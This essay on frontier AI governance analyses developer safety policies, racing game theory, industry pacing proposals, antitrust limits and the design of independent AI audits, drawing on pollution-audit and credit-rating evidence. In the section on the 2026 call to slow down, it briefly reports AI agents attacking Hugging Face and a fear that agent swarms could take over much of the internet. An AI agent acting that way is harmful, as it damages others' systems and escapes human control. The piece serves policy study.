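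Outside checks are limited. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a third party reviews about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. Staff can report violations anonymously. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing the policy, but doesn't need the Trust's consent.

A company can also avoid a costly safeguard without openly breaking its promise, by deciding that a model hasn't crossed a vague threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the decision was more subjective than it would like.

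The company can also weaken the safeguard. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its stricter security standard to protect models from sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. Anthropic argued that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. That may be right, but Anthropic reached this conclusion just before the requirement would have become expensive.

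### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

The three leading developers promise different things. The table compares Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025). OpenAI still called its framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026.

| Framework | What the developer promises | What can release it from the promise |
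|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | To maintain its existing safeguards against biological and chemical weapons and publish its view of the risks; in some competitive situations, to delay a model that could automate AI research | For the delay: it has no clear lead, and a close rival lacks strong safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | At "High" capability, to have adequate safeguards before release; at "Critical", to have them during development too | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
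| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | To release the model generally only after an internal body accepts the case that the risk is low enough | Other developers don't adopt similar measures |

All three frameworks let the developer do less if its competitors do less. OpenAI sets four conditions for relaxing its requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

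The clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it, according to Fortune (2025). One argument for it is that strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model. But OpenAI decides whether it has met the conditions, and a third developer could then cite OpenAI's weaker safeguards to justify relaxing its own. The requirement that OpenAI announce the change is probably the most useful condition, because it gives customers and regulators a chance to object.

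### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the change the most significant update to the policy so far. Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections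 would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen.

Since 2024, Anthropic's policy had allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the government to regulate. The rewrite made dependence on rivals the general rule. Critics object that if Anthropic had always meant its pledge to work this way, it could have written that into the earlier policy.

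Much of the new policy concerns disclosure. Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including whether it thinks their benefits justify those risks. It also publishes safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". If it justifies going ahead mainly by the risks that other developers already create, its board and the Trust must approve. The company must therefore tell more people about a bad finding than before, but it is less often obliged to stop because of one.

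Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay if it needs to in order to match them. It makes no promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a pledge would be hardest to keep.

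Anthropic can still pause in other circumstances, and says it would strongly consider doing so. A defender of the new policy could add that a pledge the company would abandon under pressure was never worth much. But employees and journalists could hold Anthropic to the old pledge, and breaking it would have been embarrassing, whereas a decision not to pause now usually breaks no promise.

### Two developers with the same flaw

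A simple game shows why a developer may ship an unsafe model even if it would prefer that every developer fixed theirs. Two developers find the same flaw in their new models. Each must decide whether to fix it or ship the model as it is, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are invented and measure what each developer gains.

| | B fixes | B ships unfixed |
|---|---|---|
| A fixes | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 3, B gets 10 |
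| A ships unfixed | A gets 10, B gets 3 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If developer B fixes the flaw in its model, developer A gets a payoff of 10 by shipping its own model unfixed and 8 by fixing it. If B ships unfixed, A gets 5 by doing the same and 3 by fixing. A does better by shipping whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both therefore ship and get 5, although both would have got 8 if they had fixed the flaw. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

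Shipping is worth 2 more than fixing in both columns, so any penalty above 2 for shipping unfixed makes fixing the better choice, whatever the other developer does. With a penalty of 3, for example, shipping yields 7 and fixing yields 8 if the rival fixes. If the rival doesn't, shipping yields 2 and fixing yields 3. If the developer thinks it has only a 25 percent chance of being penalised, the penalty has to be above 8 to have the same effect.

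A conditional promise can work without any penalty. Suppose A will fix its model if it can see that B is fixing its own, and will otherwise ship it unfixed. B then gets 8 if it fixes and 5 if it ships, so it fixes. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors follows this logic, but it works only if each developer can check what the other is doing. This is one reason to place outside evaluators inside the companies.

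Restraint can also last if the developers face the same choice at every release. Suppose each fixes its models until the other ships an unfixed one, after which neither ever fixes again. The developer that first ships an unfixed model gains 2 once and loses 3 at every later release. That is worthwhile only if it values each release at less than 40 percent of the one before. But the prospect of later losses won't deter a developer that expects the next model to settle the competition for good.

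### A race for the first powerful AI

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled that last case in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In the model, several teams race to build an AI so powerful that only the first one matters. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

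A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e stands for enmity: a team with e at 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e at 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. A larger μ means differences in skill matter more compared with cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2 and e at 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

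| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

When every team's capability is known, the leader's choice of safety depends on Δ, its lead in capability over the second team, and e, the share of the payoff a team loses if its rival wins. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by going just below s − Δ, which gives the second team a payoff of about s − Δ. If the second team accepts defeat, it gets s(1 − e). It will accept defeat as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or full safety if Δ/e is above 1. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader takes only a tenth of the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. With a lead of 1 or more, it can choose full safety and still win.

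Information about rivals can be dangerous because two teams that know they are almost level can see that a small cut in safety will decide the race, so they keep undercutting each other on safety. Teams without this information can't tell whether a cut would make any difference to the race, but they know it would make their own AI more dangerous. Having more teams adds to the danger, partly because the top two are then likely to be closer together.

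More information can raise or lower the danger. With two teams, μ at 1 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 0 when neither team knows either one's capability, 56 percent when each knows only its own, and 42 percent when each knows both. The chance is lower in the last case because a team that is clearly ahead finds out that it can be careful and still win.

These results depend on the assumptions that the winner takes everything, no court or regulator penalises carelessness, every precaution slows a team down, and teams choose their safety level once and can't make agreements. Real developers, however, release competing models every few months, and some safety work makes a product better. If finishing second were still profitable, teams would have less reason to take risks with safety.

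The information in the model is also about capability, not precautions. The result is therefore no argument against letting evaluators verify a rival's safeguards, which could make a conditional promise possible. It is more relevant to published findings that an AI model has crossed a dangerous threshold, because competitors can learn from them how far ahead the developer is.

Anthropic's promise to delay only while it has a significant lead resembles the leader's strategy in the model. According to Amodei, American frontier developers rarely lead one another by more than a few months, or Chinese developers by more than six to twelve months (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)).

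### The call to slow down together

On September 12, 2026, two months after employees called for slower development in an open letter, Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the whole industry slow down. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

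He proposed that developers allow embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek an understanding with China. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. A developer that accepts the other steps when its rivals do not is in the same position as the developer that gets 3 in the game.

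*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that, within hours, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal for joint restraint. Altman also committed OpenAI to admitting evaluators. Endorsing joint restraint is easy because each company gains if the others slow down too. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

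Trump signed a voluntary agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on September 29. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, each company monitors its models during training and use and has an internal team check that the controls work. Each also brings in an outside auditor or evaluator and appoints an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes the problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to develop standards.

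The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It may bring safety findings to directors who would otherwise not have seen them, much as the signing rule for toxic emissions made chief executives look at the totals. But it sets no penalty for ignoring those findings and no limit on the pace of AI development. Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summarises the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

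### Competition law

American law makes it risky for developers to agree on a slowdown. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that opponents could describe a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. A law on cooperative research gives only partial protection.

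The waiver Amodei requested would let competitors discuss joint limits. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* also alleges regulatory capture and predicts a cartel that would benefit companies like Anthropic.

The objection is reasonable, because a safety agreement can look like a cartel to outsiders. In the game, fixing together raises each developer's gain from 5 to 8. Two companies that agreed to delay models for no safety reason might also profit, since they would save money on research without either falling behind the other. A waiver would be easier to defend if it covered only specified safeguards, excluded prices and customers, and let a public authority attend the talks.

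Competition law doesn't stop a developer from slowing down on its own, or a government from imposing the same rule on all developers. Amodei thinks regulating all American frontier developers is the most effective method, because it also covers companies that refuse to cooperate.

### From September to December

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) turned from agreements between companies to legislation. He wants developers to assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and he wants authorities to have the power to stop a model that fails an independent test or lacks adequate safeguards. He would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Under his proposal, states could pass stricter laws in most areas, and complying with the rules would not protect a company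 from lawsuits.

Anthropic is testing a shorter version of the waiting period on itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. These steps and the training delay announced that day show that a developer can accept some disadvantage even if its rivals don't. But 14 days is less than a quarter of the minimum that Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone, as the game would lead us to expect.

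Frontier developers kept releasing models during these months. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Anthropic then paused further general releases of frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

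Amodei believes that competition can also improve safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the game, this loss of staff would be a penalty for shipping without a fix. thezvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices because they want the job, which would give other companies a false impression of what recruits care about. Even if the effect is real, it is probably strongest for practices that are cheap to copy, as with pressure campaigns.

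Critics in Congress want to take the choice away from developers. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei opposes a halt, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build such systems first. An American ban would leave Chinese developers free to continue, and so, to a lesser degree, would the waiting period he proposes.

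## Who does the testing and who pays for it

Amodei's proposed law would let authorities stop a model that fails an independent test, so who runs the test would matter a lot. It also matters to insurers, judges and customers, because they can't repeat the test themselves and will risk money or base a legal decision on the result only if they trust the tester.

A lenient auditor hides bad results and also makes good ones nearly uninformative. Suppose 50 out of 100 new models have a dangerous flaw. If the auditor finds and reports every flaw, a pass means the model is safe. If the auditor overlooks or conceals four out of five flaws, 90 models pass and 40 of them are dangerous. A model that passes has a 56 percent chance of being safe, compared with 50 percent before the audit, so an insurer has little reason to lower the premium for covering it.

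Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the developer chooses and pays them. Imagine an auditor that earns a profit of $1m a year from a developer and expects to keep this client for five more years, unless it reports a serious flaw. Reporting one would cost it $5m. If it would lose $20m when someone exposed a softened report, it can expect to make more money by softening the report as long as the chance of exposure is below 25 percent. It can do this without inventing anything, by picking an easier test or giving the developer the benefit of the doubt.

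### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists changed auditors' incentives and measured the effects. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have needed a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Under the original system, the factory hired and paid the auditor.

A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

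Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 factories, and a random half of them came under a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
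3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The engineers also checked some factories under the old system. Auditors reported that 7 percent of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that the factory complied.

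Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to make such a false report. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations under the new one. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors. This result also counts against the view, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to Max Bazerman and his co-authors, that auditors deeply involved with a client find it psychologically impossible to be impartial. Some false reporting continued, since 39 percent of the auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the engineers' readings.

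The factories responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as 28 percent. The economists belong to J-PAL, a research network. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. When a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its electricity in over 70 percent of cases. When a factory was less than 50 percent over the limit, it did so in under 10 percent of cases. In terms of the inequality, honest audits raised p for all factories, but L was large only for the worst polluters.

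The size of the reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very high readings at factories under the old system. Capping the top 1 percent of readings shrinks the estimated reduction to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues believe the high readings are genuine, since those factories had a history of violations.

The experiment also can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of them together. The accuracy bonus seems to have helped, since auditors under the new system began to report much higher pollution at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But they all got it at once, so there was no randomized test of the bonus itself. The changes probably also depend on each other. An auditor assigned at random still can't do the work if the fee doesn't cover it, and a generous fee achieves little if nobody checks the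 readings.

Gujarat's regulator approved the reform in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of public policy. J-PAL reports that software now assigns auditors at random and that factories pay a fixed fee. Factories still fund the audits, but they can no longer use their payments to reward a favourable result.

An AI audit is harder to check by repeating it than a pollution measurement is. Engineers can measure a chimney's emissions again with the same instrument and compare the result with a legal limit. But two competent teams can test the same model for dangerous abilities and disagree, because the result depends on their methods and how hard they tried. Repeating a sample of tests would catch an auditor who made up results, but might not catch one who put in too little effort.

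### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies, which estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, also depend on the companies they judge. Since the 1970s, borrowers have usually paid for their own ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest ratings to many securities built from risky mortgages, and those securities then lost much of their value.

Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that the need to win business affected credit ratings. Griffin and Tang compared the team at one agency that issued ratings for complex debt securities with the team that monitored them afterwards. The monitoring team, which had less to do with winning business, was more accurate, and the gap in accuracy predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that charged issuers and one that charged investors. The ratings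 differed more when the agency that charged issuers had more business at stake. The two agencies may also have used different methods, but that would not easily explain why the difference grew with the amount of business at stake.

Reputation didn't prevent this, even though a few large agencies dominate the market and each has a lot to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets give auditors better incentives, but conclude from recent American history that reputation isn't enough without government oversight. Frontier AI is likely to have few auditors too, so their reputations may offer the public similarly limited protection.

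In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge for ratings upfront. An issuer that disliked its rating could then no longer withhold the fee, but it could still take its next security to another agency.

### Who tests AI models now

Most safety tests of AI models are the work of the developers themselves. Outsiders add to these tests under several arrangements:

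| Tester | Who pays | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | The developer | The developer, within disclosure laws |
| Invited outside evaluators | The developer or the evaluator's donors | Both sides, under a private contract that the developer can strongly influence |
| Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | The institute, within its agreements with developers |
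| Evaluators embedded in the company | Whoever the agreement names | Depends on the agreement |

Of these testers, only the developer can normally stop a release. The British institute has no legal power to demand a model or delay its launch, so it relies on developers to give it access. The European Commission, by contrast, can fine a developer that refuses it access.

Independent funding solves only part of the problem. METR, for instance, has a policy of not accepting payment from developers for its evaluations, but it still needs early access to their models. A developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluator next time. A government institute faces the same risk, and ministers may also want the developer to invest in their country.

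The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 should see much more, including what managers do about a bad result. But access alone doesn't give evaluators a right to publish or a veto. If the developer pays them and can end the arrangement at any time, it has much the same influence over them as a Gujarat factory once had over its auditor. A fixed term, with funding committed in advance, would weaken that influence.

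### The audit laws of 2026

California's governor signed two laws on AI audits on September 9, 2026. The first, SB 813, creates an official status, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with proven expertise. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary and says it takes effect on January 1. A state agency then has until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify.

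A developer can choose its own verifier or not hire one. According to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the developer may pay the verifier at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This arrangement resembles New York's deal with the rating agencies and has the same weakness, because a verifier may still hope that a favourable report will bring it more work.

A failed audit has no automatic consequence under SB 813. The developer can keep selling the model, and missing a standard doesn't by itself make the developer liable for harm. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can consider that an audit took place, but the audit doesn't settle the case. The verifiers' yearly reports to the state must cover their methods and funding, but not what they found at each company. Weil explains that an earlier version of the bill would have protected developers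 from some lawsuits if they passed.

California's other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. The state must set up a public register of auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the law bars auditors from seeking a job with a company while auditing it, and from having financial ties likely to impair their independence. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration and face action by the attorney general. The summary mentions no penalty for a company that fails its audit, and no role for the state in assigning auditors to companies.

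Lawmakers also weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs at the companies they audit. An earlier version would have made them wait 12 months after an audit. Under the final rule, an auditor can apply to the developer as soon as the report is finished, unless another part of the law prevents it. The hope of a well-paid job could influence the report as much as the hope of another contract.

A Connecticut pilot lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five verification organisations. According to Weil, their certificates would help a company defend itself in court but would not protect it completely. He expects developers to choose and pay the verifiers under such schemes. A company that failed verification would not get a certificate, which would matter to the company only if it thought somebody might sue.

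Weil reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. Officials would then learn of a bad finding even if the developer wanted to keep it quiet. But the developer would still choose the verifier, so it could look for one that was unlikely to find much.

### Paying regulators for vigilance

Many of these laws are based on the idea of a regulatory market, in which the government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and each AI company has to use one of those regulators. The regulators compete, which should encourage them to invent better tests. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study how the government should pay the regulators.

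In the model, AI companies race to release a powerful new system, and skipping safety work makes them faster. A regulator first decides whether to invest in good tests. The companies see its choice and then decide whether to do the safety work. If the regulator catches a company skipping it, the company has to slow down. When good tests are likely enough to catch unsafe companies, companies do the safety work if the regulator has invested in those tests and skip it otherwise.

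Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays a regulator unless it misses unsafe behaviour that it should have detected. They prefer this to a bounty for each unsafe company caught because a careful regulator deters unsafe behaviour, and would then have nobody to catch and earn nothing.

A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose good tests cost a regulator 1, the government's payment is 3, and a careless regulator never catches anyone. For each company, the regulators earn:

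| How the government pays | Careful regulator | Careless regulator |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in every case | 2 | 3 |
| 3 only for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| 3 unless the regulator misses an unsafe company | 2 | 0 |

Only the last method makes it worthwhile for a regulator to be careful. The bounty would work if companies stayed reckless whatever the regulator did, since a careful regulator that caught 80 percent of them would earn 1.4 on average. But once a careful regulator deters companies from being reckless, it has no one left to catch and the bounty stops paying.

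Vigilant incentives work only if the government discovers what the regulators miss. The table assumes that it finds every missed case. If it finds only a share v of them, a careless regulator expects to earn 3(1 − v), and being careful pays better only when v is above one third. A government that hands testing to private companies therefore has to keep the ability to do some itself. Bova and colleagues also warn against paying regulators too generously, because they may then slow down companies whose systems pose little risk. They make an exception for systems that could do great harm to outsiders.

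The accuracy bonus in Gujarat resembled a vigilant incentive. Auditors earned it for a correct reading, whether the factory was clean or dirty, and the engineers' visits revealed what the auditors had missed. The experiment therefore gives the model some real-world support, though it did not compare the bonus with a bounty.

The model matches companies with a regulator, so it doesn't show what happens when developers choose their own, as they would in the proposed market. In that market, a regulator with a reputation for leniency could attract more clients, and the extra fees might outweigh what it lost when the government found problems it had missed.

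### Comparing the designs

Assigning auditors at random removes the reward for leniency most directly, and it is part of the only design here that researchers have tested in an experiment. Random assignment would be harder to arrange for frontier AI, because few organisations have the necessary skills and a new auditor needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in such markets. Developers may also fear that a hostile government would assign them a hostile auditor, as Anthropic might after its dispute with the Pentagon. Drawing at random from a list of accredited auditors would limit that danger.

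If all developers paid fixed fees into a shared pool that paid the auditors, no single developer could cut an auditor's pay. But auditors would still have a reason to please developers if developers could choose which auditor the pool paid. The fees would also have to cover the real cost of the work, which audit prices in Gujarat did not.

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first, which reflects the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which they recommend for the leading developers in the near term, auditors see more confidential material and examine the whole company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

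These levels would help a buyer or an insurer distinguish a thorough audit from a superficial one, but they wouldn't make a lenient auditor stricter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A separate body would check the auditors' work, as the engineers checked readings in Gujarat, and could withdraw their accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI or help to insure it, so they may benefit if demand for audits grows, though their proposals would also subject such organisations to stricter supervision.

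Weil would leave the assessments to insurers. Developers would still choose their insurer, but an insurer that attracted customers by overlooking flaws would eventually have to pay more claims. Insurers have much less reason to look for harms that would cost more than the policy limit, or that no court would make the developer pay for. For those harms, an assigned auditor whose work a public body rechecks seems better, provided the government can act on the auditor's findings.

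## How incentives distort the findings themselves

An honest auditor can report only on the evidence that exists, and developers produce most of it. When a bad finding has serious consequences for a developer, the developer can avoid them by fixing the danger, but also by skipping the test, withholding the result, or training the model to pass while the danger remains.

These alternatives may cost much less than a repair. The hypothetical developer described earlier fixed its fraud flaw at a net cost of $500m when it faced a 30 percent chance of a $2bn penalty. Suppose it could instead spend $20m on restricting who saw the test result, which would cut the chance of exposure to 5 percent. Hiding the flaw would then cost it $120m on average, and the fraud victims would be no better off. The penalty would have to exceed $9.6bn for fixing the flaw to be cheaper.

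### A duty to disclose can discourage testing

If companies have to publish bad results, they may do less to find them, as Polinsky and Shavell (2010) showed in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, a company learns how dangerous its product is only if it pays to find out. Customers can't tell whether a company that publishes nothing has found bad results or never looked.

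For example, suppose customers would pay a total of $100m for a developer's model if they knew it was safe, and $40m if they knew it was flawed. Half of all models are flawed, so an untested one is worth $70m to them. Testing a model would cost half of the developers $10m and the other half $50m.

Suppose the law requires developers to disclose every result. A test then leads to sales of $100m or $40m with equal probability. The average is $70m, the same as without a test, so no developer pays for one.

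If developers may keep quiet, those with cheap tests run them and publish only the good results. Customers suspect that some silent developers are hiding bad results, so they pay only $60m for a model without a published result. A developer that tests earns $100m half the time and $60m otherwise, which averages $70m after the cost of the test, compared with $60m if it doesn't test. Customers can then identify a quarter of the models as safe, whereas under the duty to disclose they would learn nothing about any of them.

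A company can hide bad findings by staying silent, because some silent companies haven't tested and outsiders can't tell which ones. In the earlier theory of voluntary disclosure, every seller knew its own quality, so buyers could infer from a seller's silence that its quality was low.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, voluntary disclosure leads companies to test more than mandatory disclosure does, but it also lets them sell products they know to be dangerous. Either effect can be larger, so Polinsky and Shavell don't conclude that voluntary disclosure is better. Under strict liability, voluntary and mandatory disclosure work equally well, because companies compensate customers for any harm and customers no longer need the information.

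The example also leaves out repairs, which are the main reason to test an AI model. If the developer could remove the flaw for $20m and prove it to customers, testing would earn it $80m on average even under the duty to disclose. It would test as long as the repair cost less than $40m. A duty to disclose therefore mainly discourages developers from looking for flaws that are expensive to fix. If the flaw endangers outsiders, the developer has little commercial reason to look under either rule.

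One remedy is to require companies to test their products as well as disclose the results. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if governments could perfectly control what companies investigate, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. For example, American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must expose their products to a flame for 30 minutes but don't have to check whether the smoke is toxic.

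A developer can also comply with a duty to test AI models, like the one in the EU's AI Act, without trying very hard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that assessments may not reveal everything a system can do. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5 percent to 100 percent. The model turned out not to be dangerous, but Meta's tests could not have shown that.

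### Lawyers and safety research at Meta

Some of the most detailed allegations that a technology company discouraged safety research also concern Meta, though they are about social media and virtual reality rather than AI models. Jason Sattizahn, who was a researcher there for six years, testified to a Senate subcommittee (*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, 2025). He says that after Frances Haugen leaked internal research in 2021, Meta made researchers on sensitive subjects get a lawyer's approval for their plans, data and reports.

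According to Sattizahn, Meta removed survey questions about psychological harm because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. He also says it had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them. According to a letter from Senator Blackburn's office, researchers had instructions not to ask teenagers anything that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image. If these accounts are accurate, the leak made bad findings more damaging to Meta, and Meta responded by producing fewer of them.

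Meta denies the claim. *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (Savage, 2025), by another former researcher, quotes a spokeswoman who said that the claim rested on a few examples "stitched together" to fit a false narrative. Savage rejects that reply.

Some internal documents support the allegations. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia examined four of them from 2022 and 2023. Her ruling, *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, states that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove," "block" and "limit" their research. One concern was that investigators could use it to show that Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had used this advice to obscure its liability, so Meta could not keep the documents confidential. She did not decide whether Meta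 had used the advice this way. Meta described the exchanges as "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions," according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*.

In January 2026, however, two California courts let Meta keep the same documents confidential, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports the company. One of the courts had sworn statements from the employees and found that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice both still existed. In July the appeals court in Washington left Judge Williams's ruling in place because it saw no "clear and indisputable error" (the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026)).

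The Chamber reasonably argues that lawyers have to be able to correct careless writing, since an employee's guess that "this is negligence" may become evidence once it is written down. But one of the California courts also held that a lawyer's advice about what future research to do and whether to publish it stays confidential, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. Under that rule, a lawyer could advise an AI developer never to run a test, and outsiders would be unlikely to find out.

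### What developers leave out of their reports

A developer that has run a test can still choose how to present it in the system card, the report it publishes with a new model. In its April 2025 system card for o3, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, but could not yet do so. The model matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests, and did so well on the other that OpenAI said the test was nearing its limit. OpenAI didn't explain why these results ruled out the dangerous ability, or which result would have changed its conclusion.

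This was common at the time. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) assessed that report and two others, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, against a checklist for describing chemical and biological tests. None of the three developers said concretely what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong. Google DeepMind gave no human scores for comparison. When Reed and colleagues added scores from experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat them on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

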